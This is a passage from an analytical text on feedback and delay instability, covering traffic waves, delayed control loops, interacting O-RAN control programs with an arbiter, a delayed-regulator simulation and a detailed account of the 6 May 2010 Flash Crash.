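The investigator could instead look for the car that made the slowdown worst. The first follower added 0.2 mph to the dip and the twentieth added 1.2 mph, so the twentieth seems six times as responsible, although both responded in the same way. A fairer test is to replace one car with one that slows by exactly as much as its leader. The final dip then shrinks by 9%, whichever of the 20 cars is replaced. This test assigns each car equal blame, but it also makes each car's effect seem small.

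In the experiment by Stern and colleagues, the behaviour of one car determined whether there was a wave, but that does not mean this car was at fault for the jam. When its controller was off, it was driven much like the other 20 cars, and the researchers could presumably have put the controller in any of them.

Blaming the shared rule makes more sense for the seven identical sedans, because the manufacturer could have chosen stronger gains or a longer gap. Ordinary traffic has no single designer, and its stability also depends on how closely the cars are packed. *An accident?* (2008), a news report on Sugiyama's experiment, attributed such jams simply to too many cars on the road. That explanation is compatible with blaming the way people drive, because either more space or a different response to the car ahead could have prevented the jam.

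## Feedback that arrives late: a 5G cell and a simulated regulator

In the cruise-control tests, a delay of about a second worsened an amplification that the cars would have shown anyway. In other loops, delay alone causes the instability. Controllers in these loops would be stable however strongly they corrected if their information were current, but their corrections produce growing swings once that information is old enough.

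### Correcting an error that has already gone

Suppose an office is 1 degree too warm. Its air-conditioning unit cools the room by 0.2 degrees a minute for every degree the thermometer reads above the target, and warms it at the same rate for every degree below. If the thermometer is up to date, the cooling slows as the room approaches the target, and the room never gets too cold.

Now suppose the readings are ten minutes old. The room reaches the right temperature after five minutes, but the thermometer still shows it a degree too warm, so the unit keeps cooling at full speed. The reading starts to fall only at minute 10, when the room is already 1 degree too cold. When the reading reaches zero, at minute 15, the room is 1.5 degrees too cold, and the next swing leaves it about 2.1 degrees too warm. If the readings are six minutes old instead, the first overshoot is only 0.7 degrees and the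 swings die out.

To find the limit, write u for the error, b for the rate of correction (0.2 per minute here) and D for the delay. The error changes at the rate

du/dt = −b × u(t − D)

At the boundary between shrinking and growing, the error swings steadily, like the sine wave u = sin(ωt), whose rate of change is ω cos(ωt). The correction is −b sin(ωt − ωD). If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωD = π/2, this equals b cos(ωt), and the two sides match when ω = b. The boundary is therefore at

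bD = π/2

or about 1.57. The error dies out if bD is smaller and grows if it is larger. In the office, the limit is a delay of 7.9 minutes. At the limit each full swing lasts four times the delay, which gives an investigator a rough way to check whether a known delay could explain an observed oscillation.

A loop can be stable and still overshoot. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, states that the error shrinks without changing sign up to bD = 1/e, about 0.37, and that between 0.37 and 1.57 it swings back and forth, with each swing smaller than the last.

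Many programs correct in steps instead of continuously. If a program removes a fraction k of the error that it measured d steps ago, the swings die out only if k is below

2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

according to Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, and about 0.15 with ten. The cooling unit with k = 1.2 that passed its test alone would therefore fail if its readings were one step old. For that unit, a one-step delay has the same effect on the limit as a second identical unit. With both, k would have to be below 0.5.

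Giladi and colleagues studied computers that train one neural network together without waiting for one another, so that each correction is based on parameters that the others have since changed. They took a network that had already learned to classify images, added delay to its training, and looked for the highest learning rate at which training didn't drive it away from its solution. That rate fell in inverse proportion to the delay, much as the formula predicts. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness*, found that slightly old information need not slow this kind of training, but very old information makes it diverge. Adding more computers may not speed it up, because the corrections become more out of date.

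Delays are rarely all the same length. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proves that a loop responding to a fixed mixture of older and newer readings is stable whenever a loop with a single delay of the same average length would be. An engineer who knows only the average delay can therefore use it in the criterion, at the risk only of judging a stable loop unstable. The theorem doesn't cover delays that change from one moment to the next.

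Delay can also undo a remedy for instability. Optimistic learners, which forecast the next payoff from the latest one, spiral towards the equilibrium in matching pennies. In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) proved that these learners spiral outwards if payoffs arrive even one step late, at least when nothing limits their strategies. Learners spiral outwards when m − n + ½ is positive, where m is the delay in steps and n is the weight on the forecast. Optimistic learners have n = 1, so a one-step delay gives +½, the same as for ordinary learners (n = 0) with no delay. Raising n to m + 1 restores convergence, but the guarantee requires a learning rate (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 times smaller than with no delay, or 15 times smaller for a delay of four steps.

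### Two programs on one 5G cell

Mobile networks have many such loops. An open standard called O-RAN lets an operator buy control programs for its base stations from different companies. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) distinguishes xApps, which act on timescales from 10 milliseconds to a second, from the slower rApps.

Conflicts between such programs are older than O-RAN. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4G example in which two functions change the same handover setting. One lowers it to move users out of a crowded cell, and the other raises it to stop phones from switching cells too early. Each function repeats its change after the other reverses it. *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks* (Combes, Altman and Altman, 2012) modelled such functions as control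 loops and proposed a way to stabilise them when they run in parallel. Wadud and colleagues point out that a single company used to write all the functions and could list their interactions in advance. An O-RAN operator, however, may have to combine programs whose code it cannot inspect.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, tested two such programs on a working 5G system with a simulated radio link. The cell had 51 resource blocks to allocate, the units into which a base station divides its radio capacity. It served two slices, parts of a network that the operator manages separately for different kinds of traffic. Slice 1 needed low latency, or quick delivery of data, and slice 2 needed high throughput. Each slice had a quota of blocks, and if the quotas added up to more than a set cap, the base station scaled them down in proportion.

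Each program acted every five seconds:

- The latency agent added 2 blocks to slice 1's quota if its data took longer than 18 milliseconds to arrive. It also added 2 to slice 2's quota if that slice received less than 8 megabits per second.
- The energy agent lowered the cap by 2 blocks if less than 72% of the capacity under it was in use, and raised it by 2 if more than 92% was.

When the latency agent enlarges slice 1's quota, it creates spare capacity. The energy agent treats this as waste and lowers the cap. Slice 1's data then takes longer to arrive, so the latency agent enlarges the quota again. Neither agent has any information about the other. Natanzi and Tang estimated that a change takes about seven seconds to appear in the agents' observations, so an agent can take a second step before it observes the effect of the first.

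It is less clear that this loop should oscillate. A larger quota leads to a lower cap, and a lower cap leads to a larger quota. These are two reversals, and in the rings of bidders an even number of reversals made a disturbance reinforce itself. The loop would therefore push the quota up and the cap down until something stopped them. Natanzi and Tang argue that delayed overshoots and the limits on both settings produce a limit cycle instead. But their published proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't rule out the quota and cap settling at a limit.

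They ran the system under four regimes, five times each. Every run lasted six minutes and included two periods of heavier traffic to slice 1. In the fourth regime, an arbiter called AURA checked each proposed change before it took effect. It accepted a change only if the quotas would fit under the cap, slice 1 would keep a minimum quota, the setting had not changed in the past eight seconds, and the change was at least 1 block.

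The averages for each regime were as follows. The swings are in resource blocks and exclude the first 40 seconds.

| Regime | Swing in slice 1's quota | Swing in the cap | Swing in the cap, second cycle | Slice 2 below its throughput target | Slice 1 above its latency target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% of windows | 82.8% |
| Latency agent only | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0% | 81.7% |
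| Both agents | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with arbiter | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3% | 92.9% |

The arbiter reduced the cap's swing from 8.4 blocks to 0.4 and almost eliminated the shortfalls in slice 2. Natanzi and Tang conclude that two agents with reasonable aims destabilise each other, and that an arbiter can prevent this and needs no information about how either agent works.

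### Did the agents destabilise each other?

The arbiter's effect is clear, but the evidence that interaction caused the trouble is weaker. Only the energy agent can change the cap, so the cap could not move when the latency agent ran alone. Natanzi and Tang write that the swing is zero whenever either agent runs alone, but their four regimes did not include the energy agent alone, which would have been the informative comparison. Since traffic rose and fell during each run, that agent might have moved the cap on its own.

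The oscillation was also small. In the second traffic cycle, the cap swung by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, and 2 blocks is a single step by the energy agent. According to Natanzi and Tang's theory, a limit cycle should have an amplitude of at least one step for each control period in the delay, with the number of periods rounded up. With 2-block steps, a five-second period and a seven-second delay, the minimum is 4 blocks, which the cap reached in only one run. The 8.4 in the headline result also includes the first cycle. In the second cycle alone, the arbiter reduced the mean swing from 2.0 to 0.4 blocks.

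Slice 2 fell short more often with the latency agent alone (55% of windows) than with both agents (40%), so the interaction did not cause these shortfalls either. As the latency agent enlarged slice 1's quota, the quotas exceeded the cap and the base station scaled both down. Some of the shortfall may also have come from the simulated radio. In preliminary tests, one phone could lose service because the simulator ran short of computing power, sometimes when the quotas were uneven. Natanzi and Tang chose traffic levels meant to avoid this.

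Slice 1's latency is the hardest result to interpret. It was above the target in more than 80% of windows under every regime, which Natanzi and Tang attribute to the noisy simulated radio. The latency agent would therefore have had reason to raise slice 1's quota most of the time, whatever the energy agent did. This makes it hard to detect the cap's effect on latency, which the loop depends on. Latency was worst with the arbiter, even though slice 1 had a larger quota than under fixed settings. When Natanzi and Tang fixed the settings at the values the arbitrated runs had reached, 87.0% of windows missed the target, which leaves about six percentage points unexplained.

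The agents did not learn, either. Both followed fixed rules, which Natanzi and Tang chose so that nobody could attribute the results to a sophisticated program. This is a sensible way to study interaction, but it provides little evidence about agents that use language models or reinforcement learning, which they expect networks to use. They also kept the delay and the step sizes constant, so the experiment did not test whether delay was the cause.

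Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in a test on real radio equipment, reported in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*. They ran programs that divided a cell's capacity among slices and reserved some of it for individual phones. In 17 minutes with five phones, their software logged 11 episodes in which a slice's allocation kept changing. They did not attribute the episodes to the interaction between the programs, because varying traffic can produce the same pattern.

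### Waiting before acting again

Of the arbiter's three checks, only the minimum wait deals with delay. Over the five arbitrated runs, the arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 on the feasibility check and 11 on the minimum wait. The minimum change check rejected none, because the agents always moved by 2 blocks.

The starting values explain much of this. The quotas began at 22 and 18 blocks under a cap of 48. Two steps by each agent bring the quotas to 26 and 18, which exactly fill a cap of 44. At that point, the latency agent can't enlarge a quota, and the energy agent can't lower the cap, without breaking the feasibility rule. The arbitrated runs settled at these values, so they were calm largely because neither agent could go further. Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent ask for a larger quota and a higher cap in one proposal.

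The case for minimum waits therefore rests more on theory than on this experiment. When the cooling unit has k = 1.2 and readings one step old, acting at every step makes the swings grow. If it acts at every second step instead, each reading already includes the effect of the last correction, so the error shrinks as it would without delay. However, the unit does not respond to new disturbances until the wait is over.

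Building a wait into each unit doesn't prevent growing swings if two units wait and then act together. AURA is stricter because it measures the time since *any* agent changed the setting, so only one of the two could act. But it times each setting separately, so one second after the energy agent lowers the cap, the latency agent may enlarge a quota using readings from before the change. Because the loop between the agents runs through both settings, it still contains some stale information despite the wait.

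Even an imperfect wait limits how often a system can reverse. *System Relaxation for Interpretable and Adaptive Network Control* (2025) proves that a network with a minimum wait W between route switches can switch at most 1 + T/W times in a period T, with T/W rounded down. An eight-second wait would allow at most 46 switches in a six-minute run.

Engineers already use such waits. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers, can add copies of a program when demand rises and remove them when it falls. According to its *Horizontal Pod Autoscaler* documentation, the software follows the highest recommendation from the last five minutes by default, so it can add capacity at once but removes it slowly. *KEP-853*, a Kubernetes design proposal, recommends such a window for users who expect a lot of "flapping". Waiting only before removing capacity makes sense when spare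 capacity costs less than a shortage.

A badly designed waiting period can penalise the wrong party. Internet routers can temporarily ignore a route that keeps changing, a practice called route flap damping. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, reported that it severely penalised well-connected sites, because many connections multiply the update messages that routers exchange. Many operators turned it off, but Pelsser and colleagues recommended changing some of its settings instead.

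An arbiter can also wait before intervening. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulated an energy-saving program and a coverage program that made opposing requests for transmission power. Its method tolerates a conflict or postpones acting on it, depending on how long the problem lasts and how confidently the software predicts that service will suffer. This reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%.

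### A regulator that reacts late

A regulator also needs time to collect information and decide what to do. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a population whose members gain from "radical" behaviour but risk punishment for it. The regulator bases its response on how common that behaviour was some time ago. If x is the share of radicals, it changes at the rate

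dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [a − C × p(x(t − D))]

Here a is the advantage of radical behaviour before any punishment, C is the loss from being punished, and D is the regulator's delay. The probability of punishment, p, rises along an S-shaped curve as the observed share of radicals grows. The curve's steepness is k, which in this model is unrelated to the fraction of an error that a controller removes. When k is high, the regulator switches abruptly from tolerance to a crackdown.

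At the equilibrium x\*, the expected punishment pC equals the advantage a. Near it, the model reduces to the delayed air-conditioning unit, with

b = k × a × x\*(1 − x\*) × (1 − a/C)

and the critical delay is again π/(2b). Suppose k = 10, a = 1, C = 2 and the equilibrium share is 0.5. Then b = 10 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the critical delay is 1.57/1.25, or about 1.26 time units. A regulator twice as sharp could tolerate only half that delay. Itkin proves that past the limit the swings do not explode. They settle into a limit cycle whose size grows gradually as the delay increases.

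Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities, with three kinds of decision rule. Fixed agents chose at random with constant probabilities and ignored the regulator. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the delayed alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and any recent punishment, but kept no memory between steps. The third kind used Q-learning. Itkin called a run a "runaway" if the share of radicals exceeded 40% at any point in the second half of its 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of runaways among 50 runs.

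| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Itkin's abstract describes the learners as "only partially resilient (66% at delay = 20)", where 66% is the failure rate, 33 runs of 50. Radicals' average share in the second half of those runs never exceeded 30%, so "runaway" does not mean that they took over. The figures also depend on Itkin's choice of threshold. Raising it from 40% to 50% lowers the reactive agents' failure rate at a delay of 20 steps from 96% to 64%.

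The reactive agents give the clearest evidence that delay can destabilise a group. All 50 runs were stable without delay, and 90% were stable at a delay of two steps, but 62% ran away at three steps. The fixed agents show that the feedback loop is necessary, though their design all but guaranteed this result. They do not respond to the regulator, so their b is zero and no delay can make bD too large.

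Itkin concludes that learning "buffers" the effect of delay, and the learners ran away less often than the reactive agents at every tested delay of four steps or more. Without delay, however, only about 42% of the learners' runs were stable, and most of the others oscillated without crossing the 40% line. Learning therefore caused instability when the regulator was prompt and helped only when it was slow. The learners' failure rate was still rising at the longest delay in the table. In a separate experiment that used a sharper regulator, it reached 72% at a delay of 30 steps.

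The reason for the learners' advantage is uncertain. Itkin attributes it to memory, because a Q-learner's estimates retain the effect of past punishments and discourage the agent from exploiting every quiet period. But these learners also gave new evidence a weight of only 10% and acted at random 8% of the time. A slow response means a small b, so the system can tolerate a longer delay, and random actions keep the agents from all moving together. Itkin lists random exploration among the features that could damp the oscillations. Testing slow or noisy reactive agents could help distinguish these effects from the effect of memory, but the experiments included only one reactive rule.

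The simulation supports the direction of the formula's prediction but not its exact value, because the steps don't correspond to the equation's units of time. At a delay of 15 steps, raising k from 3 to 40 increased the learners' runaway rate from 16% to 64%, which matches the formula's prediction that sharper regulators are more fragile. On a more densely connected network, the three kinds of agent ranked in the same order, but 27% of the reactive runs ran away even without delay.

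Itkin also tried a regulator that learned how hard to punish but had the same delay. Runaways fell from 32% to 20% of runs, while milder oscillations rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaways could be due to chance.

### Old information that does no harm

Delay does not destabilise every loop. Itkin cites 2012 work by Iijima on a class of models whose equilibrium stays stable no matter how long the delay is. Alboszta and Miękisz, in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, show that the effect of a delay depends heavily on where it enters. They studied a population in which each of two strategies does better when it is rarer, so the stable state is a mixture of both.

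In one version, players imitate whichever strategy earned more some time ago. The equilibrium is stable if the delay is short, but the population oscillates around it if the delay is long. In the limit of very small time steps, the boundary between these cases is again bD = π/2. In the other version, players produce offspring according to their payoffs instead of imitating, and the offspring join the game after a delay. The equilibrium is stable however long that delay is.

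Among the imitators, the old information determines how fast and in which direction the population moves, so the population can keep moving long after it has passed the equilibrium. Among the parents, it determines the mix of strategies towards which the newcomers pull the population. That mix is never further from the equilibrium than the population was when the parents played, so although the newcomers can carry the population across the equilibrium, they can't make its swings grow.

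## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The two programs on the 5G cell acted every five seconds, but trading programs can react to one another within thousandths of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs took part in a crash of the American stock market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell about 1,000 points, or 9%. Most of the fall happened within minutes, and prices recovered nearly as fast. No news about the economy or the companies explained the crash, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

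The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released the main official account of the crash on 30 September 2010. It is the second of three reports on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Traders had been nervous all day, largely because of the debt crisis in Greece. By the afternoon prices were volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an asset manager, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract, traded in Chicago, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Waddell & Reed owned shares, and selling E-minis would protect it if share prices fell.

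At first there were enough buyers. Some were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. Others were *arbitrageurs*, who buy in the cheaper of two linked markets and sell in the more expensive one. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, or the shares of the companies in it. This passed the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

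Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-mini fell by about 3%, and SPY fell with it. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all contracts traded, yet bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, trading reopened at about 1,056.50 and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

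Many individual shares were still falling. Sharp price moves had caused trading firms' systems to pause automatically, and some firms then traded less or withdrew. With so few real buyers left, some sell orders were matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder bids of as little as a cent that dealers post when they do not expect to trade. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were nearly back to their levels before the drop.

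### Selling more because others were trading

Waddell & Reed's program targeted sales equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such a rule is meant to keep a large order from swamping a quiet market, because the program sells less when others trade less. It works badly when others are trading in response to the program.

The high-frequency traders that bought from the program did not want to keep the contracts, so they soon sold them, often to one another. Every resale added to the volume without bringing in a new investor willing to hold the contract. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. In the 2014 slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argued that this "hot potato" trading sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

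The strength of this loop depends on how often the contracts change hands. Suppose each contract the program sells is traded n times within a minute, counting the program's own sale. One extra contract of volume makes the program sell 0.09 more contracts in the next minute, which adds 0.09n contracts of volume, so the loop gain is 0.09n. If n is 5, the gain is 0.45, and volume settles at about 1.8 times what the other traders would have produced alone. If n is 12, the gain is 1.08, and both volume and the program's sales grow by 8% every minute until something stops them.

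The true value of n is unknown, but the 14 seconds before the halt show how misleading volume can be. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts in that time, which would have allowed the program to sell another 2,430, about 12 times as many as those traders added to their holdings. Most of the effect of that last burst would have come after the halt, so any acceleration before the halt must have come from earlier rounds of the same trading.

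A second loop worked through the price. Many investors had placed *stop orders*, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next stop order. This loop does not depend on the 9% rule, and it can run even if the first loop's gain is below 1.

Most of these programs were adaptive systems that followed fixed rules, as far as anyone outside the firms can tell. The sell program never revised its 9% target, and a stop order has only one threshold. The high-frequency traders' code is secret, and some of it may have learned from results over days or weeks. The regulators' account does not depend on any program having changed its rules that afternoon.

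### Five seconds without a trade

The exchange's halt was designed to interrupt the second loop. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the exchange's software paused trading if a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. For the next five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to set a new starting price.

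When trading resumed, the sell program had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts left, and it kept selling as the price rose. So even if its order triggered the crash, selling at that pace was not enough by itself to keep the price falling. Other traders' reactions must have mattered too, and the pause gave those reactions time to change. It also gave buyers time to place orders, which ordinary trading had been filling faster than new ones arrived.

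The halt is much less informative about which reaction mattered, because it simultaneously stopped the resale of contracts, the triggering of stop orders and everything else that depended on new trades. An experimenter would have wanted to stop each of these separately.

Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the halt caused the recovery. By their reading of the data, prices kept falling after trading resumed and began to rise only about 15 seconds later. They also found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange, which normally responded to E-mini price changes within about 8 milliseconds, stopped responding after the halt until about 2:55. The halt may have ended the fall in E-mini prices, but it may also have helped to disconnect the E-mini market from trading in SPY on Nasdaq.

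### Was the order too large for the market?

The regulators' explanation begins with the size and speed of Waddell & Reed's order, which produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. The firm had sold on a similar scale before without causing a crash. According to the joint report, that earlier program took account of price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

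The exchange objected the next day that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May, and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were being filled (CME Group, 2010). It described the orders as a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and said the market had clearly been falling before they began. It added that its own safeguards had worked as designed.

These numbers are accurate, but they do not show that the order was harmless. A program that aims for 9% of the volume will end up with about 9% however much damage it does. Volume also counts a contract each time it changes hands. In the 14 seconds before the halt, the high-frequency traders traded 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. It is more useful to compare the order with the number of contracts that other traders were willing to keep.

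Kirilenko and colleagues could estimate that number because the CFTC gave them records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. They classified more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. During the fall, accounts building up a short position over the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than accounts building up a long one bought. The high-frequency traders and the slower market makers had together handled 45% of the volume on the three previous days, but they never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, a small capacity compared with an order for 75,000.

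*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring time by the pace of trading instead of the clock. It examines five crashes and losses, including those of 1929 and 1987, and finds that imbalances that looked small were extreme enough to explain the falls.

CME Group's claim about the state of the market was better supported. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order large but "basically unremarkable", since the firm had made similar trades for decades. The same program might have attracted no attention on a calmer day. Kyle, who blamed the sale, also noted that price falls earlier that day had left few buy orders to absorb it.

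### Traders who did nothing unusual

Public criticism after the crash centred on high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the 16 most active high-frequency accounts had behaved differently during the fall. They found that the second-by-second relationship between these accounts' holdings and the price was much the same as on the three previous days, but that ordinary market makers' behaviour changed significantly.

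The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Kyle concluded that they were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. They bought in the first minutes, which slowed the fall. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts quickly, and the price dropped further.

The high-frequency accounts' usual way of trading helps to explain the drop. Kirilenko and colleagues studied trading on the three days before the crash, looking at the last 100 contracts sold at each price before the price fell. Among these contracts, high-frequency accounts made 55% of the sales that accepted an existing bid, compared with 34% at other times. Right after the price fell, their share was only 15%. They tended to take the last bids at a price before it fell, and they did much the same on 6 May.

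This is harmless if new bids soon replace the old ones, but it can do more damage when bids for only about 1,000 contracts are left in the whole market. A rule can therefore contribute to a crash without having changed, just as each of the seven sedans on the test road amplified a slowdown while its cruise control worked normally.

The study's records cover completed trades but not orders that traders placed and then cancelled. They can therefore show that the high-frequency accounts kept trading, but not whether those accounts withdrew bids that would otherwise have slowed the fall. The study also found no significant change over 13 minutes, but this does not prove that there was none.

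### Orders that were never meant to trade

In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation, and the CFTC brought a civil case against him. Both accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. He had used a program that placed large sell orders a few steps above the current price and kept moving them so that nobody could accept them. Other traders can see such orders and may take them as a sign that the price is about to fall.

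Sarao's program typically added 2,400 contracts, split evenly across four price levels. On 6 May his orders amounted to about $200 million, and he changed or replaced them 19,000 times. Aldrich and colleagues found support for the government's case in the data. In the half hour before the crash, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by far more than was typical that spring, and the excess was in the deeper part of the order book, where Sarao had placed his orders.

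They then estimated how much such orders move the price by testing, over 34 days of trading, whether an excess of sell orders predicted the price change in the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). In the minutes before the halt, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points, about 37,000 times as much. This small effect was statistically significant only if they included the day of the crash. Several other days that spring had a similar excess of sell orders and no crash.

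Terrence Hendershott, the government's expert, had found a significant effect of a similar size. The two analyses therefore disagree more about whether the average effect is real than about its size. A stronger argument for the prosecution would be that averages from ordinary days are a poor guide to a market close to collapse, where a small push might matter a great deal. Aldrich and colleagues accepted that they could not rule this out. If a program had stopped trading because it detected such imbalances, Sarao's orders could have contributed to the crash. But many of the day's millions of other actions could then have contributed too, and he could not have foreseen the result.

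Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, but his plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash. IHS Markit, a financial data company, compared him to a looter during a blackout, who deserves punishment but did not cause the blackout.

### Two markets that came apart

Another explanation is that arbitrageurs stopped trading between Chicago and New York. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue this in *The flash crash*, using order-book data and Waddell & Reed's own trading records. While arbitrageurs are active, a large seller of E-minis in Chicago is in effect also selling to buyers of shares in New York. If they stop, the seller has to rely on buyers in Chicago, and the price there falls further.

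They estimate that the usual link between E-mini and SPY prices broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, and recovered nine minutes later. Yueshen added in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash. At the worst point, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Waddell & Reed was selling in the cheaper market, which by this estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

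This evidence explains the depth of the fall better than its start. The E-mini had been dropping steeply for about three minutes when the link broke. A steep fall can also break the link, so it is uncertain which caused which. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

Aldrich and colleagues propose a way the fall could have broken the arbitrage link between the E-mini and SPY. Arbitrageurs have limits on how much they may hold in each market. On a normal day the E-mini is sometimes cheaper than SPY and sometimes more expensive, so their purchases and sales roughly cancel. On 6 May the E-mini led the decline, so they would have had to buy it repeatedly. Once they reached their limits, they could not have bought more, even with an obvious profit available. The market would then have had fewer buyers because it had already fallen so far, which is another feedback loop. This is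 a conjecture, because the firms' limits are not public.

### Old prices that looked new

Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the public record of trades. About 18% of the day's trading in SPY took place outside the exchanges. From 2:42:45, some of these trades began to reach the public data feed late, and the delay grew steadily. The rules required firms to mark a trade as late only after 90 seconds, so old prices appeared unmarked among current ones for about three and a half minutes, and the reported price of SPY seemed to jump back and forth. On 6 May there were 878 quarter-seconds in which the highest and lowest reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. None of the other 33 days the researchers checked had more than one.

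It makes sense for a program to stop trading when it cannot determine the true price. If late data caused enough programs to stop, the market would have lost buyers just when they were needed. Unlike the programs on the 5G cell, which acted on old information, these trading programs may have stopped because they could not tell which information was old.

Heavy trading could equally have caused the delay by making brokers fall behind. The timing is inconclusive. The fall had begun before the first late prices appeared, and according to the researchers, the market turned upwards about half a minute before the late trades were properly marked. They suggest instead that the late reports paused at the turning point, perhaps because of the exchange's halt. They call these findings preliminary, and nobody has published which data the trading programs were using.

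### A crash without a large seller

Aldrich and colleagues built a simple simulation to test whether fast trading and a shortage of other traders could produce such a crash. Ordinary traders buy, sell and place orders at random. Two fast traders watch the price. If it has fallen by at least two of its smallest steps, they sell to everyone bidding at the best price and place new orders one step lower. If it has risen by as much, they do the reverse. A run counts as a crash if the price moves more than 5% in either direction within about a minute.

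The researchers ran the simulation 100 times at each level of participation by ordinary traders. They then repeated the runs with a steady seller, which they simulated by raising from 50% to 54% the chance that an ordinary trader sells instead of buying.

| Chance that an ordinary trader acts at each step | Crashes without the seller | Crashes with the seller |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
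| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

The seller made crashes more likely at every level, which fits the regulators' account, but the number of ordinary traders mattered much more. When there were few of them, the simulated market nearly always crashed, even without a large order.

The simulated seller also does not react to volume, so these crashes do not depend on the 9% rule. They come from fast traders that the researchers designed to follow the price. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a price loop *can* cause a crash by itself, but it provides no evidence about the volume loop. Aldrich and colleagues also say that their fast traders are not meant to represent real ones accurately.

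### Where the explanations conflict

Many of these accounts describe different parts of the same afternoon. The order could have started the fall, the high-frequency traders could have sped it up, and the arbitrageurs' limits could have deepened it in Chicago. One account treats Waddell & Reed as the cause and another treats it as the victim, but both could be right, because a firm can set off a fall and then lose money by selling into it.

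Some accounts of the crash contradict each other. CME Group and the regulators' staff cannot both be right about whether the order was too big for the market, and the account-level data support the regulators. The 2015 case against Sarao is hard to reconcile with the 2010 report, which explained the crash without him. The measured effect of his orders was tiny, so it is doubtful that he reduced liquidity before Waddell & Reed's order set off the crash, as a defender of both accounts could argue. It is still disputed whether the halt or the data feed ended the crash, because the two events were seconds apart.

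More data may not settle what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the afternoon, and that researchers do not have the code of the programs that took part. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". The trigger may matter little to a regulator, who has to prevent the next crash, because another could take its place, as in a line of unstable cars. It matters more to a court, which has to decide what one person did.

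### New rules and later crashes

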